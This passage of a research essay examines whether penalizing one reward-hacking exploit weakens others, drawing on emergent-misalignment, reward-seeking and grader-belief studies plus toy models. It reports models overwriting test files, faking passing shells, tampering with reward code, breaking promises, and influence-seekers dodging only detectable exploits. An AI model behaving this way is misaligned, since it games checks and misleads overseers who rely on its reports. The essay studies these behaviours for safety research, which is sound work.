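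Adding these directions to the untouched model misaligned up to 45% of its answers. Removing them from the activations throughout a bad fine-tune cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The result comes from a single model that had already been through assistant training, so it cannot show whether pretraining or assistant training created the structure.

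### What happens when training pushes the other way

Wang and colleagues have some evidence on removing behaviour, which is what a penalty has to do. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good examples. With secure code, 35 small steps, about 120 examples by their count, reduced misalignment to 0.1%. With correct health advice, which contains no code, the same number of steps reduced it to 0.5%. The health examples apparently weakened something that many behaviours shared.

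The original behaviour, writing insecure code, was harder to correct. After correction, the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model corrected with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also warn that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

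Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to distrust quick recoveries from misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After 40 safe examples the misalignment almost vanished, and even the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and the model could move back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

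This shows that the effect of a superficial property of the corrective data can look like a change of character. It does not refute the GPT-4o result, since Rao and colleagues studied one smaller model and mainly one subject, and two quite different sets of good examples worked on GPT-4o. Even after a correction seems to have worked, cues from the original training can bring misbehaviour back, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

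The most useful evidence on when removing a behaviour in one context also weakens it in others comes from refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned models to answer harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. The training contained nothing harmful, but the models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. For the persona argument to hold, the effect of a penalty would have to spread in a similar way, though here the spread was undesirable.

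This happened only when training demanded a large change from the model's initial behaviour and no superficial cue let the model fit the examples without changing its refusals in general. With the size of the demanded change held roughly constant, compliance with harmful requests differed more than tenfold depending on whether such a cue was available. Neither demanding a larger change nor removing the cue helped on its own. Each combination in this comparison used a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable.

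Both conditions have counterparts for exploits. For exploit A, the test file is such a superficial cue. If the model seldom uses A when the penalty begins, the penalty requires only a small change. The finding therefore predicts that a penalty would spread most when the exploit is already common and the flagged attempts share little except cheating.

### Blocking the shared features

Researchers can also act on the shared features directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, using a search much like the one in the GPT-4o work. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with an extra term in the loss. For a feature *k* that bad training turns up, with activation *z*ₖ in the model and *z*ₖ⁰ in a frozen copy of the original, the extra term is

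λ · max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)²,

averaged over the tokens of the training answers and summed over the features. For features that bad training turns down, the difference has the opposite sign. The term is zero unless the fine-tuning moves a feature in the bad direction.

Features found with financial advice alone cut misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data almost as well as before. The narrow habit could therefore be separated from the broad misalignment, at least for a while.

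When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the one with the blocked features, so those layers did not need to change. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the signal was already present there. A new search found other features at the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the rate lower. The evidence suggests that the model reached the same behaviour through features that nobody had blocked. This displacement inside the network happened while the training data still called for bad advice, so training kept rewarding any features that produced it.

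Nadaf's results differ from BLOCK-EM's on whether the narrow habit can survive alone. Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning eliminated both the narrow bad advice and the broad misalignment. This may partly be an artefact of measurement, because Nadaf scored both on the same alignment scale. Anything that raises alignment everywhere therefore lowers the measured narrow habit. Nadaf's intervention was also stronger, since it removed whole directions, while BLOCK-EM only stops 20 features from moving the wrong way.

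Removing the same directions after training, while the model answered, cut misalignment by only about a third. Edits to the weights also failed. In one test, Nadaf edited the weights to remove the persona directions, but it took no stronger a push than before to make the model misbehave, and the directions formed again almost exactly where they had been.

Pushing against a persona can even backfire. In one experiment in Nadaf's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), steering a model away from the persona during bad fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, based on one run without steering and one with it on a seven-billion-parameter model. The proposed explanation is that the steering pushed the persona below its normal level and the optimizer compensated by strengthening it. The paper also cites earlier work in which removing suspect directions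 during training, without pushing the opposite way, reduced the same problem about tenfold.

### Spread that fades with distance

These experiments mostly test whether misbehaviour spreads at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied where it spreads, and their results challenge the idea of a single bad character. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average activation of the bad training prompts. After the bad training, they scored how harmful the model's answers were.

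In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The mean rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before bad training. The −0.73 slightly overstates the relationship because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

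When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by half on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each misaligned model, the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Directions from models trained on chat-like data were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.77 for medical and financial advice and 0.80 for medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes. Directions from models trained on different formats showed little similarity, with values of −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code and −0.12 for medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code.

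Removing a model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A model instructed to be evil behaved differently because its harmful answers showed no consistent relation to distance.

The persona account can explain some of this. The bad models that Nadaf found to share a direction all learned from advice on medicine, finance or sport, and Li and colleagues also found this kind of agreement. Distance in activations is not a neutral alternative to personas either, because the activations may themselves encode who is speaking. But a model that had adopted a single villainous persona should behave badly on distant prompts too, and these models did so much less. The distance measure also failed to predict what happened when the researchers paraphrased a prompt or added a random token to it, and they tested only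 supervised fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment also appears less reliably than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Vetter and colleagues found it in all four of their models, but they used different data and ran each experiment with a single random seed.

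Together these findings suggest a third position between narrow suppression and a wholesale change of character: a correction spreads by degrees, and spreads most to behaviour that the model represents as similar. The earlier model in which exploits share features can express this. If φ_A and φ_B list the features of exploits A and B, a penalty lowers B's score by a fixed fraction of the fall in A's:

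*s* = (φ_A · φ_B) / (φ_A · φ_A),

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the odds of A fall by a factor of 100, as before, those of B fall by 100 to the power *s*, which gives these shares in the running example.

| Overlap *s* between A and B | B's share after the penalty | Corresponding account |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 21% | the correction makes B worse |
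| 0 | about 14% | narrow suppression |
| 0.2 | about 6% | weak spread to a dissimilar exploit |
| 0.5 | about 1.6% | strong spread to a similar exploit |
| 1 | about 0.2% | one disposition behind both |

The values of *s* are invented, and nobody has measured them for real exploits. On the graded view, different exploits belong on different rows. Hard-coding the answers to visible tests might be close to overwriting the test file, while flattering a user might be far from it. If a strong persona account is right, every exploit belongs near the bottom row.

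### From learning misbehaviour to unlearning an exploit

Nearly all of these experiments train a model to misbehave, whereas a penalty trains it not to. The persona evidence applies to penalties only if the exploit depends on a shared feature at the time of the correction. A coding model may instead overwrite tests out of a habit specific to coding, in which case a penalty would have little persona to weaken. The reward-hacking models scored zero on the main misalignment test, which leaves this possibility open, but they also became more deceptive, which suggests that the exploit is connected to other dishonesty.

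The penalty must also be able to change the feature. Training on written examples of good answers realigned GPT-4o. A penalty supplies no such examples, so the model can learn good conduct only from the honest attempts it already makes. GPT-4o had also picked up its misalignment in a short fine-tune just beforehand, which may be much easier to undo than an exploit that a model has practised through a long run of reinforcement learning.

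Finally, avoiding A has to be evidence of honesty. Marks and colleagues describe a model that must keep its instructions from the developer confidential. It could be trained to answer that it cannot share them or that it does not know them. Both answers protect the secret, but they predict that training on the second would produce a character more willing to lie. An attempt without A is similarly ambiguous, because it could come from a diligent coder or from a cheat who has worked out what the monitor checks. Examples without A would therefore be evidence against the careless corner-cutter but not the careful one, who would account for a growing share of any remaining cheating.

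## What would a penalty teach a model that seeks reward?

A cheating model that has worked out what its monitor checks may well be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions by what it believes its grader rewards. On this account, cheating comes from the model's aim of getting reward and its beliefs about how to get it, rather than from a character, as in the persona argument. A penalty on exploit A could weaken that aim, so that the model cheats less everywhere. It could also teach the model only that the grader punishes A, and the model would then keep looking for whatever the grader does reward.

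### How training could favour a motive

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) gives a widely used account of where such an aim might come from. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside the network that affect what the model does in some or all contexts. Researchers could in principle measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence by causing behaviour that earns reward.

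The prediction also depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as habits left over from pretraining, the simplicity of a motive, and the amount of reasoning it requires each time. Priors and rewards combine roughly as in Bayesian updating. If we treat the patterns like the options in the earlier formula for KL regularization, training multiplies each pattern's old probability by exp(*r*/β). With β = 0.1, a pattern that starts out 1,000 times less likely than its rival but earns 0.7 more reward per task overtakes it, because e⁷ is about 1,097. If it earns only 0.5 more, the factor is about 148 and the rival remains more likely.

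A motive, in this framework, is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will bring about some result. The essay's example is a coding model whose reward adds up the tests it passes and a reward model's score. A model that wants only correct code loses some reward, because some tests are wrong and only wrong code passes them. A model that wants reward loses none, and neither does one with a well-chosen bundle of narrower motives, such as passing every test whether or not the test is right. A model with an unrelated long-term goal also loses none if it earns reward to keep its influence. These last three models behave alike in training, so which one training produces depends on the priors rather than the rewards.

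### One motive or many tricks?

A model can also cheat without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped and never reasons about how a grader will score it. A penalty on skipping would remove the habit, but there would be no broader motive for it to weaken. A reward-seeker, however, may not cheat at all if it believes that the grader rewards honest work. Cheating is therefore an unreliable sign of reward-seeking, and good behaviour does not rule it out.

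There are still reasons to expect a general motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) supports the earlier case against piecemeal rules by arguing that every task can reinforce a general goal, while a trick is reinforced only on tasks where it works. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns this argument into a toy model that separates an AI's attempts involving reasoning about reward from those that do not. Each kind of attempt has its own skill level on each task. That skill improves as the AI uses that kind of attempt more, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar ones.

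On a single task in the toy model, reasoning about reward takes over only if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. As the tasks become more varied, a smaller initial tendency to reason about reward is enough. Each tenfold reduction in that tendency multiplies the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay presents it as a hypothesis and describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. If it is right, small experiments with a few kinds of task will understate how much reward-seeking arises in commercial training, where the tasks are much more varied.

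Some large models already show signs of seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved partway through a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When a user asked one checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, it answered 4. On tests built to provoke such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about their grader in 30–32% of attempts and acted on what it seemed to reward in 39–42%. These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, but they show that reasoning about the grader can change what the model does.

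### Does learning one exploit teach others?

If training on some exploits makes a model use quite different ones, the model has learned something more general than a set of tricks. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this in *Investigating reward hacking*, using about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code could alter the inputs from which the grader computed its answers. EleutherAI fine-tuned open models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

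When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without such a request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Both models could find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become inclined to use them without being asked. A penalty might therefore act on a general tendency to use exploits in one family of models, but have little such tendency to act on in another.

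Other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models on 1,073 short conversations in which the assistant games a scoring rule that the user has described. The conversations covered 35 kinds of harmless task, such as writing poetry. The trained models went on to game new rules and, when they could choose, preferred graders who knew less. The trained GPT-4.1 also tried to cheat in 94% of games in a chess environment quite unlike the training conversations. But on some questions, the trained models were worse than the originals at avoiding a behaviour when the prompt said that the grader would punish it. A model that had learned to seek reward should have been better at this. The trained models may have partly learned a simpler rule, such as doing whatever the scoring criteria mention.

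An exploit can also change form as it spreads. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to override the test file in number puzzles cheated differently on ordinary programming problems, by copying the visible tests' expected answers into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 3% before training on the puzzles to 38% afterwards. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

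Beigi and colleagues found that exploits also spread between code gaming and sycophancy, which have less in common. Training on code gaming alone raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Their defence transferred too, but the part that carried over was the auditor, a detector that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability *a* that an answer is genuine. The method multiplies the answer's reward by *a*^γ. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%.

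An auditor trained on overlong answers cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Each such test used a fresh model, trained under the auditor's supervision from the start. The result therefore shows that one detector can recognize several exploits, but not that correcting a model for one exploit makes it less inclined to use another.

Learning to hack does not always change a model broadly, either. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding environments, without telling the models what the exploits were. Both learned to hack reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in new environments, though unevenly. They often tried only the first exploit they came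 up with.

The trained models scored about zero on tests for broad misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The researchers' best guess is that the training taught the models a set of strategies and at most a weak drive to use them. They add that the training may simply have been too short or too focused on software engineering. If their best guess is right, penalizing one strategy would leave most of the others in place.

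### Motive, belief and habit

Suppose, though, that a model does seek reward. In the running example, write the score of each option as

*z*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ + *w* · *b*ⱼ,

where *h*ⱼ is the model's habit of choosing option *j*, *b*ⱼ is the reward it expects from that option, and *w* is the strength of its motive. On a hard task, let the model expect an average reward of 0.5 from honest work and 1 from either exploit. Set *w* to about 3.2, so that this difference multiplies the odds of each exploit by five. Before the penalty, the shares are the usual 60% honest work, 30% A and 10% B. The penalty can then work in several ways, and the model may later come to believe that the grader accepts both exploits after all.

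| What the penalty changes | A | B | All cheating once the model believes the grader accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| The habit of using A | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| The belief about A (expected reward now 0) | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| The beliefs about A and B (now 0 and 0.5) | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| The motive (*w* falls to 0) and the remaining habit of using A | 0% | 3% | 3% |

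These numbers are invented, but they show that a drop in unpenalized exploits can look like broad correction when only the model's beliefs have changed. Exploit B falls to 3% if the model stops wanting reward. It also falls to 3% if the model wants reward as much as ever but infers that a grader able to catch A will probably catch B half the time. The model's behavior differs between these two cases only when its beliefs about the grader change again.

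The gradient indicates which of these changes to expect. Suppose the penalized tasks offer only honest work, which earns 0.5 on average, and exploit A, which now earns 0. The model starts with A on a third of attempts, so the average reward *V* is 1/3. The earlier formula *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *V*) gives a push on A's score, and hence on the habit, of −0.11. The push on the belief about A is *w* times as large, or −0.36. The push on the motive is

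∂*V*/∂*w* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *V*),

which comes to about −0.06. This sum is the covariance between the rewards the model expects and the rewards it gets. It is negative here because the model expects A to pay more than honest work, and A pays less. Once the model has learned that A earns nothing, the covariance turns positive and training strengthens the motive. In this toy model, then, a penalty weakens reward-seeking only while the model is mistaken about its grader.

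The invented scales affect the sizes of the pushes but not the change of sign. The calculation treats habit, belief and motive as separate numbers, but in a real network they share weights, and nobody knows how easily training can change one without the others.

Højmark and colleagues make the same argument in words. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalize the strategy behind its behaviour. They cite earlier work in which training against covert misbehaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this support preliminary.

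A mistaken belief can make a model behave worse or better. *The behavioral selection model* describes a well-meaning model that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might leave its aims unchanged but convince it that the developers wanted hard-coded answers. The essay also considers a model that graders catch using an exploit a few times early in training. That model never tries the exploit again, and it behaves well because it never finds out that a subtler version would have earned reward.

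Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first to try a correction of this general kind. It trained a model on increasingly serious forms of gaming, from echoing a user's politics to falsifying a checklist, and then gave the model access to its own reward code. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training away the sycophancy substantially reduced the tampering but did not stop it. The experiment cannot show whether the retraining weakened a motive or changed a belief.

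### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a way to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants works poorly, because capable models often recognize the statement as a test and respond to that. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as fact. Their method, Contrastive SDF, has four steps:

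1. The researchers choose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact one-line expression (a comprehension) or with a loop. They also choose an authority to set against the grader, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents for each side, which present the grader as rewarding comprehensions and, say, users as preferring loops. The documents describe only what each side wants and never how AI models respond, so they contain no behaviour to imitate.
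3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority, the grader gap is

*R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*),

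where *R* is the rate at which a copy uses *f*. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its solutions and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both sides has a gap near zero. Rates near 0% or 100% cannot move much further, so the researchers usually compare log-odds.

The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns one authority's preference may assume that others share it. In an early version, the researchers changed what a model believed about one authority at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing them. Likewise, a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them might be trying to please users,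 on the assumption that users like them too. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right authority for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

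They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to edit unit tests for reward. For the comprehension style on short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 86 points in the trained GPT-OSS 120B and 33 in the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one exploit had made these models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, at least in code.

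This result is compatible with the experiment in which the same two base models learned only a toolkit of hacks. A model can follow a grader's preference that it has learned and still do little to find out what an unfamiliar grader rewards.

The grader gap also grew as o3 trained. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from the run and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, every gap involving the grader increased from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to whatever it read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two other sets.

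The task about promises is the most relevant to penalties. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One set of documents presented the grader as rewarding finished tasks and the leadership as demanding honesty, and the other set reversed this. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set, which was close to its rate before any documents, and 9% after the second. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high after the first set as after the second in the late checkpoint, and about twice as high in the early one.

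The fall to 9% involved no reward or penalty. New beliefs about the grader were enough to make the late checkpoint mostly honest, even though the documents said that the leadership preferred finished tasks. A penalty for broken promises could produce the same improvement by changing those beliefs. But none of these experiments penalized an exploit and then measured the gap again, so they show that changing beliefs about the grader can improve honesty, but not how often penalties work this way.

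The evidence for growth comes from a single training run. The tasks were mostly short, and some models did not reliably recall the invented facts while working, so a small gap may only mean that the models had not learned the documents' content. The method also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal.

### Penalizing the motive itself

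Developers who find reward-seeking might penalize it directly. Redwood Research discusses honest tests for it, in which developers truthfully give a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if it expects developers to retrain it for this. But the test works only if the model believes the offer. Penalizing the model for setting its reward to the maximum could teach it that such offers are never genuine, and it would then pass the test while still seeking reward.

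Such training could also favour a different motive. Redwood Research describes an influence-seeker, a model that wants to keep its influence over what the deployed system does and will give up reward to do so. It would pass the test by turning down the offer of maximum reward. It would also have a reason to avoid every exploit it expects the developers to find, but not the ones it expects them to miss.

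## Is the narrow change or the broad change the simpler one?

Both main accounts of what a penalty on exploit A does appeal to simplicity. In the narrow account, the penalty would remove one habit, because making an exception is the simpler change. In the persona account, it would turn down a whole character, because adjusting a character the model already has is simpler.

Both accounts can start from a simplicity bias because "simple" has no fixed meaning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that one could interpret any preference among solutions as a kind of simplicity bias, since every preference narrows the possibilities. The bias predicts something only once we say how to measure simplicity, and different measures can favour different changes.

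### Three measures

The description length of a solution is the number of bits in its shortest description. The earlier invented figures, 20 bits for the exception and 50 for the reform, reflect an assumption that the exception is shorter. But Marty and colleagues note that the length depends on the learner, whose prior knowledge can shorten some descriptions. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to "cheats less" and one in a million to "cheats as before but never touches the test file". Then the reform takes about 10 bits and the exception about 20. In theory, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily exceed the 10-bit difference here.

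Parameter norm here means the size of the change to the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, even with no explicit penalty on large changes. *Direction Matters* (2020) attributes this to the fact that every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. For deep networks, theorists have linked one particular norm to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, which would tie norm to description length. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimize that norm.

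Researchers measure flatness, a solution's robustness to perturbation, by adding random noise to the weights and seeing how quickly the training loss rises. A flat solution sits in a large region of weight settings that all work, and a noisy search is more likely to end up in a large region than in a small one. Larger regions also take fewer bits to specify. Singling out a region that fills a fraction 2⁻²⁰ of the weight space takes 20 bits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats the large volume of solutions that generalize well as a consequence of simplicity bias, rather than a rival explanation.

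The three measures often agree, then, but nothing forces them to.

### A toy model with a shared feature

A three-feature version of the earlier model, in which exploits share features, shows how the answer can flip even under a single measure. Each score is again a weighted sum of features. The first feature is something that both exploits involve, such as aiming at a passing test by whatever means. The second belongs only to exploit A, and the third only to exploit B. Exploit A has features (*s*, 1, 0) and exploit B has (*s*, 0, 1), where *s* is the strength of the shared feature. (The overlap that the earlier table of shares called *s* is a different quantity, which comes out here as *s*²/(*s*² + 1).)

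Developers want to lower A's score by 1. If training changes the three weights by *u*, *v* and *t*, the changes must satisfy

*s*·*u* + *v* = −1,

and B's score changes by *s*·*u* + *t*. The exception uses only A's own weight, so *v* = −1 and B stays where it was. The reform uses only the shared weight, so *u* = −1/*s* and B falls by the full 1. The size of the exception is 1 and the size of the reform is 1/*s*, which makes the reform smaller whenever *s* exceeds 1.

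The smallest change of all mixes the two. Changing *t* does nothing for A, so *t* = 0. The shortest set of changes that satisfies a single condition of this kind points along the features themselves, which gives

(*u*, *v*, *t*) = −(*s*, 1, 0) / (*s*² + 1).

B's score then falls by *s*²/(*s*² + 1).

| Change to the weights | Size if *s* = 3 | Size if *s* = 0.5 | Fall in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
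| Exception (A's own weight only) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reform (shared weight only) | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest change | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.9 if *s* = 3, 0.2 if *s* = 0.5 |

In the running example, the model uses B once for every six honest attempts. Cutting the odds of A by a factor of 100 would leave B at about 0.3% of attempts if *s* = 3 and about 6% if *s* = 0.5. The same preference for small changes therefore produces something close to broad correction if the feature was strong before the penalty, and something closer to narrow suppression if it was weak.

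So far training has had to satisfy only the penalty. Now add a legitimate behaviour that the developers want to leave unchanged, such as rerunning the tests and reworking the program until they pass. It involves only the shared feature, so its features are (*s*, 0, 0), and leaving its score unchanged requires *s*·*u* = 0. This rules out using the shared weight, so training can satisfy the penalty only through the exception, and B's score does not change, however large *s* is. For *s* = 3 this change is about three times as large as the smallest one needed for the penalty alone, but it is the smallest that satisfies both conditions.

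Training can also protect the legitimate behaviour only partially. Suppose it adds a penalty of μ times the square of any change in that behaviour. With *s* = 3, B's score falls by 0.9 when μ = 0, 0.47 when μ = 1 and 0.09 when μ = 10.

A different legitimate behaviour has the opposite effect. Repairing a faulty test at a user's request involves A's own feature but not the shared one, so its features are (0, 1, 0). If training must leave this behaviour alone, *v* = 0 and the whole reduction in A's score has to come from the shared weight, so B's score also falls by the full 1 whatever the value of *s*. The behaviours that training protects therefore matter at least as much as the one it penalizes. If training has to protect both legitimate behaviours, the three features cannot separate A from them, and the model would need a new feature for their combination.

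### From three weights to billions

The same calculation works for any number of features and examples. Write *K*(*x*, *x*′) for the similarity of two cases, which is the sum of the products of their features. Let *X* be the list of training cases, including the ones that must stay fixed, and let Δ*y* be the list of changes that training demands. The smallest change to the weights that meets every demand alters the output on a new case *x*′ by

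Δ*f*(*x*′) = *K*(*x*′, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ Δ*y*.

The formula first finds the weight required for each training case, given how similar the cases are to one another. It then multiplies each weight by that case's similarity to the new case and adds the results. Suppose *s* = 3 and training penalizes A while protecting the test-rerunning behaviour. A has a similarity of 10 with itself and 9 with the protected behaviour, which has a similarity of 9 with itself. The only solution is a weight of −1 on A and +1 on the protected case. B has a similarity of 9 to each, so its change is −9 + 9 = 0, as before.

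For a neural network, the features of a case are its gradients, which list how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Researchers call the similarity computed from these gradients the neural tangent kernel. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that infinitely wide networks train like a linear model built from these gradients, and found close agreement for networks of practical size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) adds that gradient descent on such a linear model reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, as the formula requires.

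A linear approximation seems well suited to fine-tuning, because the weights start near a good solution. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training loss that pulls the weights back toward the pretrained model, and proved a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation. Their proofs assume a squared loss and plain gradient descent, but their experiments, on a language model with 125 million weights, used the usual loss and optimizer.

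On a grammar task, the strongest pull cut the weights' travel distance from 0.96 to 0.28 and the gap between the model and its approximation from 1.47 to 1.06, but it also lowered accuracy by about five points. On a sentiment task, a weak pull widened the gap before stronger ones narrowed it. The formula is therefore a guide to the effects of small changes. There is also earlier evidence that fine-tuning does not always stay in the range where the approximation works. A short penalty phase might stay in that range, but a long reinforcement-learning run that first builds up an exploit probably does not, because the gradients change along the way.

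### An experiment that measured both solutions

Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare a narrow and a broad solution in a real model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

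They then tried to make the model give bad advice only on medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded with KL regularization. They wrote parallel questions and answers in other fields, such as finance, and penalized the model for any drift from the original chat model's predictions on them. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. In terms of the toy model, the KL term protects the behaviours that share a feature with bad medical advice, so the model has to learn an exception. A weaker KL term sometimes produced a model that only looked narrow. General misalignment appeared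 when they scaled up the learned change, so the model had learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to show.

With both solutions in hand, they compared them in three ways:

1. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
2. They mixed the learned weights with noise perpendicular to them. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level.
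3. They took a narrow model, removed the KL term and continued training on the same medical data. It went back to the general solution.

They repeated the comparison with three sizes of add-on to the model, from a single vector added to the activations at one layer to a low-rank adapter (a compact set of extra weights) of rank 32, and found the same pattern each time.

The toy model reproduces the noise result. When *s* = 3 and the perpendicular noise is proportional to the size of the learned change, the noise can disturb A's score nine times as much under the exception as under the reform. This is because the exception is three times as large and its noise falls on the strong shared feature. When *s* = 0.5, the exception is more robust. So in this model the change with the smaller norm is also the flatter one, and which change that is depends on *s*.

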